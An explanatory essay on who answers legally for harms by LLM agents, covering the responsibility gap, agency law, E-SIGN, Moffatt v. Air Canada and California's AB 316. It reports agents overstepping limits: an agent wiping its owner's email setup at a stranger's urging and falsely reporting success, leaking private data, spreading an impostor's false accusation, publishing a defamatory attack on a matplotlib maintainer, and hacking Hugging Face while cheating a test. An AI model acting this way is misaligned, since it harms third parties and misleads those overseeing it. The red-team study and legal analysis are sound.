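# Who Answers for an AI Agent: Legal-Entity and Human-Centred Governance Frameworks

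## What it means to answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, with little human review of each step. The agents discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They post, negotiate, buy and sign agreements, and occasionally one harms somebody without any human having told it to. Legislators, courts and scholars disagree about who should answer for that harm. Some would hold the people and organisations behind the agent responsible. Others would create a company or other legal person that the victim can sue for what the agent does. Understanding the debate requires a few concepts from law and philosophy, most of them much older than AI.

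### Agents among people

An LLM by itself only produces text, and a program around it turns that text into action. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next step, such as a web search or an email. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or someone stops it.

Many of these steps affect other people. An agent that disputes a bill writes to a clerk who expects honesty and some courtesy. It uses a website whose terms may forbid automated accounts, and the reply may come from the other company's agent. Handling these exchanges well takes more than fluent language. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) reserves the term "social agent" for one whose decisions reflect its role, the norms around it, its relationships and its commitments. It judges most current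 systems to be weak on this, though the paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. It also points out that a language model does not by itself guarantee that commitments persist, which bears directly on responsibility. An agent may promise a customer a refund on Monday and have no record of the promise on Thursday, and the customer will want somebody to answer for it.

### Four ways of answering

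New York City's MyCity chatbot makes a simple example. The city offered it to people who wanted to start or run a business. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, lists some of its advice, all of it wrong: employers could take a cut of workers' tips, for instance, and could fire an employee for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written code to produce those answers. MyCity only gave advice, where an agent might have gone on to draft the dismissal letter and send it. Suppose an employer did fire someone on the strength of it. "Who answers for this?" could then mean four different things:

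- Explaining: who must tell the worker, or a judge, how the bad advice came about?
- Paying: who makes up the lost wages?
- Taking punishment: who, if anyone, deserves a fine or worse?
- Correcting: who fixes the chatbot and gets the worker the job back?

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews the literature on accountability in fields from politics to computer science and finds a common core. One party gives an account of its conduct, another party with a right to judge it asks questions, and a judgment follows, possibly with a remedy. The remedies listed are compensation, sanctions, correcting the error and guarantees that it will not happen again, which cover everything on the list above except the explanation itself. Accountability, then, is the duty to explain conduct to someone entitled to judge it and to accept the consequences. Liability is the narrower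 legal duty to pay for a harm or take punishment for it.

The four duties can fall on different parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. The operator, which European law calls the "deployer", starts the agent and gives it goals and access. The operator is often also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A platform runs a site or marketplace that the agent uses, and can block the agent. Any of them might have to answer to a third party, meaning someone affected by the agent who neither built nor started it, such as the fired worker.

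The agent itself is an unusual candidate to answer for what it does. It can explain its actions to some extent. Cranefield and Oren imagine a robot that delivers supplies late after an earthquake because it ran into an obstacle missing from its map. The human in charge asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rule treated a two-hour-old map as recent enough, and the human changes the rule. Punishing an agent is harder to make sense of. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that punishment presupposes someone whom other people's reactions can affect, and that present-day machines do not meet that condition. An agent also has nothing to pay with unless the law lets it own property.

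### Legal persons and empty pockets

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings and companies both qualify. A company doesn't have to be conscious to own property, sign a lease or lose a lawsuit.

In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) treats this status as a bundle of separable parts, including the capacity to own property, standing in court, the power to make contracts and legal responsibility for wrongs. An infant can own property, and a guardian can sue in her name, but the law does not hold her responsible for what she does. Companies have nearly all the parts. Kurki departs from the traditional view, which in some versions counts anything with a single right or duty as a legal person, and he grants that his own view has less precise boundaries. Its practical advantage for AI is that lawmakers can decide on each part separately. A legislature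 could let an agent hold a bank account and appear as a defendant while withholding the vote, privacy rights and everything else.

The company is an imperfect model for deciding who answers for an AI agent. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, points out that a company has shareholders, directors and officers whom the law can hold accountable. A highly autonomous agent may have no such people behind it.

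Even where a company has owners, the law may protect them through limited liability, which means they lose at most what they put into the company. If a founder invests $10,000 and a court later orders the company to pay $1 million, the founder can lose the $10,000 but not their house.

Vicarious liability helps victims by making one party pay for another's wrong. For example, a delivery firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, even if the firm did nothing wrong itself. As Zittrain (2018) puts it in the teaching materials *Zittrain Torts Playlist Spring 2018*, the employee's wrong "simply becomes the company's wrong". Treating one party's act as another's in this way is called attribution. An employer pays only for wrongs within the scope of employment, as Geistfeld (2024) explains, and courts look at the type of work and the employee's motive. Both tests are hard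 to apply to an AI agent, because its job description may be one sentence typed by its operator and it is unclear what a court would examine to find its motive.

A victim can win on all these points and still collect nothing because the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects behaviour. For example, a hypothetical company has $1 million in assets and an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the company's own expected loss is only $10,000 because it cannot lose more than its $1 million. A $40,000 safeguard that removes the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society, but the company will not buy it.

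*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in AI legal advice, where small, young companies serve thousands of users and one systematic error could produce claims far larger than their assets. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer who must cover the full $10 million will charge roughly $100,000 without the safeguard and very little with it, so the company has a reason to spend the $40,000, provided the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. The insurance has to be compulsory, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes, because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have paid.

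### The responsibility gap

All this concerns who can be made to pay. Philosophers have asked a further question, whether anybody deserves the blame, and Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody does. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires that she could foresee how it would behave.
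2. Machines that learn can act in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could control or foresee.
3. So some of the harms these machines cause have no responsible person.

Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine determines how responsibility is divided between user and manufacturer. A man who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings in use and that nobody could have predicted the result. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such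 machines, so society has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

LLM agents fit the second premise a little differently. In most of them, the underlying model stops learning before anyone uses it, so the unpredictability comes from training that nobody fully understands and from whatever text the agent reads during use. The result is similar. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does.

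The Cambridge chapter disputes the first premise instead. A driver knows that she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car when it hits him, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to take it. By the same reasoning, the owner of a self-driving car is responsible because he can foresee the kind of crash that might happen, even though he cannot foresee the particular one.

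This seems right for familiar kinds of harm. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable, so the dispute becomes how unusual a harm must be to count as unforeseeable. An operator who gives an agent an email account should expect that it may send something false. Fewer operators would have expected an agent to publish an attack on a volunteer who maintains the charting software matplotlib, as one did in 2026, but after that incident they have less excuse for not foreseeing it.

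The law often makes people pay without any finding of blame. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two standards of liability. Culpability requires that a party made a free choice with actual knowledge of the facts, while negligence requires only that the party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. Strict liability does not require even carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does even if they caged it well. *Just Strict Liability* would apply this rule to people who hand human judgment over to AI, even when they do so reasonably. A newspaper that used a robot journalist would then have to compensate anyone it defamed.

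Matthias remarks in a footnote that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts writers on the gap into "fatalists", who think it cannot be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with it. The deflationists have the better case on compensation, since a court can order an operator to compensate a victim without finding the operator at fault. But imprisoning the operator without finding fault would be unjust, so the gap remains for punishment, at least where the harm was unforeseeable.

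### Many hands

Strict liability still requires a defendant, and Baeyaert observes that such doctrines often assume a clear causal chain leading to an identifiable party.

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had been designed without lights that might have helped. The Cambridge chapter uses the disaster to illustrate the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can work out how responsible each of them is. This differs from a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible for the disaster and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

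AI agents increase the number of people and systems that shape an action. A single action may reflect the developer's training, the operator's standing instructions, a user's request, the output of a tool and messages from other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person who gives an agent a task, which the agent then splits among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

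In a simpler case, one person is responsible but nobody can find them. Anonymous operators on the internet often create this problem. It helps to have a reliable link from an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation, which is sometimes called thin identity.

### Two families of framework

For Baeyaert, the dividing question is whether AI itself should bear rights and obligations or whether human actors should remain the only legal subjects whenever AI does harm.

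A human-centred framework keeps responsibility with identifiable people and organisations and gives the agent no legal standing, so the agent is never the defendant. The responsible party may well be a company, since most developers and many operators are companies. Supporters of this approach worry that giving agents legal standing would let humans avoid responsibility. Baeyaert warns that developers could shift blame onto a legally recognised AI and would then have less reason to design and test it carefully.

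A legal-entity framework gives an agent, or a company that agents run, its own legal standing, so that it can own property and victims can sue it. The case for this is strongest where an agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The paper borrows its solution from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship that has done damage and sell it to pay the judgment when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software without having to decide whether the agent is conscious.

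The comparison is good up to a point, but unlike a ship, which has value at auction and can be in only one place at a time, an agent may have no money and may have a copy running in another country. A legal-entity framework must therefore ensure that the entity holds real money. If the agent itself is to be the legal person, the law also needs a way to tell it from its copies, which is part of what some scholars call thick identity.

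It is also unclear how often the ownerless case will come up. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, and call the dangerous ownerless ones "wolves". Farrar's closest real example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents' behavior surprised their developers, but the agents had an identifiable and wealthy owner.

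## Agents acting among people online: a laboratory study and the matplotlib case

Two well-documented cases from early 2026 involved operators far smaller than OpenAI. In one, researchers ran agents in a laboratory and recorded who asked them for what. In the other, an agent attacked a volunteer programmer online, and the person running it came forward only anonymously. The agents in both cases ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email and the files on a computer, and lets it keep working unattended.

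### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them over two weeks. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. It had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and memory files that persisted between conversations. It could run any command on its machine and change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

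The study calls each agent's operator its "owner". Other people could also write to the agent, and the lab encouraged them to try to break it. The paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded and five in which the agents mostly resisted. In one of those five, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email no matter how the researcher reworded the request.

A study like this can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The researchers were looking for failures, and they did not report every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. The agents were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. People prompted most of what the agents did, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and an agent told to act on its own tended to ask for instructions instead.

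The agent Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. Ash then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete her email. Nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting email. It suggested some partial fixes, and when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email setup on its machine.

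Chris lost a mail system that had taken a long time to get working, and he had to reinstall it by hand. Natalie did not get what she wanted either, because although Ash reported that the secret was gone, Chris could still see the message in the mailbox on the email company's website. The paper's discussion overstates the damage when it says that Ash deleted the "entire mail server". Ash later posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

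Chris learned of the request only after the damage was done, but he knew he was running an agent with unrestricted commands and an unfinished email setup, and he could have required his own approval before anything destructive. Moonshot AI could not have known about this particular mailbox, but it could have tested whether its model makes bigger and bigger offers to a stranger who keeps pressing after being refused. Ash had the most information at the time of the reset. It had labelled the step as drastic and asked Natalie to confirm it, when it should have asked Chris. It could also have suggested that she change the password.

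Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame: Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model. They decline to choose among them. Natalie seems the obvious place to start, since she asked for the reset and twice approved it, but the others all made it easier. This is a small example of the problem of many hands, and every person and company on the list can be identified and contacted.

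A second agent, Jarvis, managed the email of a fictional man called Danny. Aditya, a researcher with no authority over the agent, asked it for Danny's recent messages and then for their contents. Jarvis handed over an email containing Danny's Social Security number and bank account number. It later supplied a fuller list, which included a message with a personal secret about Natalie.

If the data had been real, this would have harmed Danny and people who had merely written to him. Those correspondents could not have prevented it, and may not have known that an agent was reading their mail. Danny could not have predicted Aditya's request, but he would have known what was in his mailbox and that strangers could contact the agent. Jarvis had at one point refused to give out the Social Security number, so it was able to treat the number as sensitive.

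It is harder to say how much the model's developer could have done. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues conclude that no agent built this way can reliably identify whose instructions to follow, and that this is a structural problem better engineering may not remove. If they are right, the developer could reduce such leaks but not rule them out. The operator's decision about which mailbox to hand over would then matter more.

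**The false accusation.** After the two weeks, Natalie posed as Chris and told Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was planning violence against him and against all Jews. She asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were writing to Natalie about it. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account there happened to be suspended. The name means "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther, so presumably no real person was harmed.

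If the name had belonged to a real person, he would have had a straightforward complaint against the impostor, who invented the lie and told Ash to spread it. His complaint against Chris would have been weaker, because Chris didn't know about the message before it went out, although he could have required approval for mass emails. Ash had no evidence for the accusation beyond the impostor's message, and sent it on without checking.

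*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, draws on the study to propose making agents "legally identifiable business entities" and having separate bodies write an agent's rules, carry out its work and check the results. Separate checking would have helped with Ash, which chose the reset, performed it and then wrongly reported that it had worked. But Chris could have had that check without giving Ash any legal status, and suing Ash would have gained him nothing, because whatever Ash had was already his. In the study, Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions.

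### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a project's code. One of them is Scott Shambaugh, whose account of what happened, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the main source for the case. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. The dates, all in February 2026, are roughly these:

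- **9 or 10 February:** The agent proposes a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, give the 9th. Shambaugh places the proposal in a 59-hour session that began on a Tuesday evening, which would be the 10th.
- **11 February:** Shambaugh closes the proposal. The agent publishes a blog post attacking him and links to it in the discussion on GitHub. It also submits code to SymPy, a mathematics library.
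- **12 February:** The programmer Simon Willison links to Shambaugh's reply on his own site; Willison (2026) describes the same sequence of proposal, rejection and attack. By this time the agent has apologised, but it is still sending code to other projects.
- **About 17 February:** The operator comes forward without giving a name.
- **By 21 February:** The agent's GitHub profile announces that it is ceasing all activity.

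Shambaugh closed the proposal for ordinary reasons. Matplotlib requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the code they submit. He had also written up this task as practice for newcomers, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone.

In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent said that Shambaugh was insecure, felt threatened by AI and was acting out of prejudice. It had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it presented some invented details as fact. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression of some comment threads, but it suggests that the post did him at least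 some harm.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh gives this as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to lose, so they could put pressure on it that nobody could put on MJ Rathbun.

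**The operator.** In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in such projects, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about the work. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before it was published, and that after the criticism began they only told the agent to act more professionally. They don't explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

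The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator says they do not know when the line about not backing down appeared.

This account comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it without an agent. His main evidence for the first possibility is the 59-hour session, in which the agent worked at regular intervals day and night and published the attack after eight hours. This seems to be good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody was steering it, since the operator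 could have sent a message at any point. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious, referring to an "alleged" agent and noting that much of the activity on Moltbook came from humans pretending to be AI.

Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the next victim how much of the attack came from the operator and how much from the agent, because a person who wants to harass someone can now easily have an agent do it. The difference would matter a good deal in court. An operator who ordered the attack used the agent much as Natalie used Ash, and intended the harm. An operator who only started the agent may have been careless, and the dispute would be about how much supervision such an agent needs.

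By their own account, the operator knew that the agent published without review. They could have had it save drafts instead, and they could have taken the post down once they heard about it, but it stayed up even after the agent's apology. The companies whose models the agent used had less information, because the operator switched between several of them and none could see everything the agent was doing. The agent itself had access to Shambaugh's reasons for the rejection in the discussion it was replying to.

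Shambaugh's main remedy was to write his own account of the attack, which he spent hours drafting that day. It seems to have worked. He was unusually well placed to do this, since he already understood how such agents operate and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. Matplotlib's rules also allow maintainers to ban an autonomous agent and report it to GitHub, according to Manita and Amari. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's GitHub account as a public record. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the operator did.

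So he received an explanation of sorts, and the agent stopped. He received no compensation, nobody was punished, and he does not mention a lawsuit in his posts.

This is one incident, and it became famous because it was strange. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar, later case in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it. The second case makes the behaviour look less like a one-off, but two anecdotes are not enough to estimate how common it is among agents.

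### Is there really no one to blame?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the matplotlib case to argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody able to answer, and that no effort helps unless the arrangement changes. Most writers, they say, treat gaps in accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They derived 20 conditions that leave nobody able to answer from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and turned each condition into a question. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

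Seventeen out of twenty sounds damning, but the score does not measure whether a victim has anyone to sue. Some of the conditions concern only the difficulty of punishing an agent, which leaves the operator's position as it was. To see what the case does show, it helps to separate three claims:

1. Nobody is liable.
2. Somebody is liable, but the victim cannot find them.
3. Nobody knows who is liable, because no court or legislature has settled the question.

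The claim that nobody is liable fits the facts poorly. A human started the agent MJ Rathbun, told it to reply without asking, and had the power to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that the operator "could have prevented the behavior". The law firm Bennett Jones, discussing the incident in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, takes the conventional view that agents are not legal persons, so the legal risk falls on those who deploy them.

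Two of the arguments in *No One to Blame* also look weaker on inspection. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, which may protect its developers against claims from its users, but Shambaugh never agreed to it. The paper also says that events moved too fast for human oversight, but they did so because the operator had told the agent not to wait. A short delay before publication would have given the operator time to read the post.

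The claim could still come true where the law requires fault and the operator took every reasonable precaution, but the operator in this case, by their own description, took very few precautions.

**Nobody can find the liable person.** This describes the matplotlib case much better. Shambaugh wrote in his first post that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook asked only for an unverified X account. Manita and Amari quote a SymPy contributor who predicted that "no human will be held accountable" for what the agent did. SymPy's rules were based on the assumption that a responsible person stood behind every contribution, and in this case one did, but SymPy could not reach them.

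Nguyen and colleagues say that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week, while Shambaugh says the anonymous statement appeared after six days. The exact timing matters less than the fact that the statement, though it offered an explanation, didn't name anyone against whom Shambaugh could bring a legal claim.

"Impossible" may also be too strong, because Shambaugh was searching as a private citizen. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order companies to hand over account records, although courts usually want some evidence first when the case concerns anonymous speech. GitHub might have held useful information, as might the company hosting the agent's server and the companies supplying its models. But this kind of search costs money and can lead only to a false name or to someone in another country, and few volunteers would attempt it over a blog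 post. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He has called for rules that would make an agent's ownership traceable, which is the purpose of agent registries.

The laboratory cases show that traceability is not enough to establish responsibility. Everybody there knew who had written to Ash, who operated it and whose model it used, but the researchers still could not say who should answer for what it did.

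Nobody has tested the legal rules in either case, though somebody could still be liable. In November 2025, UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* noted that no British court had yet given judgment in a defamation claim over AI-generated content. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back*, a commentary from a German internet research institute, says that law and policy are only beginning to catch up with harms like the one to Shambaugh.

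If Shambaugh found the operator and sued, any defamation claim would generally require a false statement of fact, so calling him insecure might count as opinion while the invented details might not. The court would have to decide whether a person "publishes" a post they never read, and how closely a reasonable person would supervise an agent with its own blog. It might also have to decide what follows if the agent itself wrote the most aggressive lines of its personality file. A California statute bars the defence that an AI acted on its own, but such a rule does not settle how much care the operator owed.

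Some of the evidence may be gone. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and its server when they shut it down. Those were the most likely places to find the operator's messages and earlier versions of the personality file. The public record on GitHub shows the agent's actions but doesn't include the instructions it was given.

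## American law: the person or company behind the agent answers

The operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous, but most businesses use AI agents under their own names, so a customer knows whom to sue when an agent makes a bad promise. American courts would draw on rules they developed for clerks, drivers and other human representatives, because few statutes or decisions mention AI agents. In a 2026 overview, the law firm Baker McKenzie calls the law unsettled but concludes that the people and companies behind the agent are generally accountable.

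### When a promise binds the company

Suppose an electronics shop has an AI agent that handles refunds by chat. The shop allows refunds of up to $200 within 30 days of purchase. A customer complains about a laptop she bought three months ago, and the agent promises her the full $900. Does the shop have to pay?

If a human clerk had made the promise, a court would apply the law of agency, which determines when a person or company (the principal) must answer for the acts of a representative (the agent). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the standard summary of this law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in 2006.

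Actual authority is the permission the principal gave the agent. It covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent needs to do to carry them out. A clerk who knows about the $200 limit has no actual authority to promise $900, and neither would an AI agent with the limit in its instructions. But the shop may also have told the agent to do whatever it takes to keep customers happy. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that instructions nearly always leave room for interpretation, and under the Restatement an agent must work out "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. If the instructions were vague enough, the agent might have had actual authority to promise the $900.

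Apparent authority depends on what the customer could reasonably believe because of something the shop said or did, so an agent's own assurance that it has permission is not enough. The shop put the agent on its website, labelled it the refund desk and displayed no limit. The agent offered the customer only what she had paid, so she had no obvious reason for suspicion. A court would probably hold the shop to the promise even though the shop had forbidden the agent to make it. The result could change if the chat window said that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, or if the customer had pasted in text designed to confuse the model.

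The scope-of-employment test decides whether an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, rather than his promises. The customer may have relied on the agent's statement and bought a replacement laptop she could not otherwise afford. A clerk whose job is to decide refunds is acting within the scope of that job when he decides one badly, even against orders, so his employer answers for the loss. By the same reasoning, the shop would answer for the AI agent. The shop would have a better argument against liability if the agent had done something unrelated to refunds, such as breaking into another company's computers.

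A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, if the harm was foreseeable. The shop would have trouble here if it had never tested how the agent responds to an angry customer. A principal is also liable for a wrong it ratifies, meaning that it accepts the act as its own afterwards. The operator of MJ Rathbun left the attack on Shambaugh online after learning of it, and Shambaugh could try to argue that this was ratification.

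### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

All these rules assume an agent in the legal sense. A comment in the Restatement excludes software, classing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Adrian McCullagh, an Australian legal scholar, defends this position in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). Legal agents agree to act for someone and owe that person loyalty. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility. McCullagh treats "AI agent" as a label for a kind of technology.

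Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed, as when a delivery firm pays for its driver's wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a startup founder who gives the market research, the prototype and the investor pitch to a team of AI agents and does not oversee them. Holding the founder vicariously liable for the agents' conduct could be difficult, because if a program cannot commit a legal wrong, there is no wrong for the founder to answer for.

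The electronics shop probably could not escape this way. If the agent is only a tool, its promise is the shop's promise, like a price printed on a receipt by the shop's till. A court would ask whether the customer knew, or should have known, that the figure was a mistake. Treating the software as a tool may even be worse for the company, because it can no longer argue that its agent exceeded its authority. Kolt quotes two critics of the other approach. The philosopher Matthew Oliver warns that if liability depends on control, operators can reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, adds that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so agency law stops assigning liability where AI systems become most autonomous.

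McCullagh's argument is convincing as an account of current law but weaker as a reason never to change that law. The Restatement's comment applies only "at present", and companies can own property and make contracts only because the law lets them. Kolt also cites scholars who think agency law suits software well, because agency law was built for agents who use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions.

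Jason Allen and Florian Gamper seek a middle position, rejecting both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must ultimately fall on a human being or an existing kind of legal person. Depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is, the law could apply fault-based liability, strict liability or prohibition. If poorly supervised systems face the stricter rules, as seems likely, this would remove the incentive that worries Oliver. The approach is hard to apply because the same agent may be predictable when it handles routine refunds and unpredictable when a customer threatens to sue, and a company buying insurance needs to know the rule before anything goes wrong.

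McCullagh also notes that existing law may leave some victims without a remedy. If an outsider hacks or manipulates an agent, the developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as weak security, contributed to the risk. That would matter in a case like Ash's, where an impostor persuaded an agent to spread a false accusation. McCullagh suggests considering compulsory insurance or strict liability by statute.

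The law has a different gap when nobody can identify the operator. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan observes that the law has long recognised non-human persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and, more recently, rivers. All of them worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without any such person, and Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Shambaugh, for example, still would not have known who was running MJ Rathbun if the agent had been a legal person.

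### Contracts that no human reviewed

Congress dealt with automated contracts in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing every step at the time. This definition easily covers an AI agent built on a language model, though Congress presumably had simpler programs in mind.

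Under the Act, a contract does not lose legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So if a company's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs, the company cannot get out of the contract merely by showing that no employee saw the order. It can still argue that the order was not attributable to it, perhaps because a stranger had taken control of the agent.

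The Act does not explain when an action is attributable. It also leaves in place other law on the parties' rights and obligations, except requirements that contracts and records be on paper. Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts room to decide. A judge would therefore have to ask, as with the laptop, what the company authorised and what it led the other side to believe.

Ohio's statute, as Trellis reproduces it, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Neither statute would help somebody like Shambaugh, who had no contract with anyone.

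In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a company tried to blame its software. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's actual policy required him to apply before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316* (2025) recounts, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed the link it gave him to the correct policy. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

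The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent. The decision comes from a Canadian small-claims body, so it does not bind American courts. The chatbot only gave information, but the case for holding the airline responsible would hardly have been weaker if the chatbot had also sold the customer the ticket.

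### California's statute, clause by clause

California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316 passed the legislature with almost no opposition and became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition does not mention agents, but it allows for varying levels of autonomy, so a chatbot, a driverless car and an AI agent would all qualify.

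Clause (b) applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the matplotlib case this would include the operator and the developers of the models, and probably the developers of OpenClaw. The clause has no exception for hobbyists. GitHub seems to fall outside it, at least if it only hosted the agent's posts. The clause is less clear about someone like Natalie, who gave instructions to Chris's agent, though she arguably "used" it.

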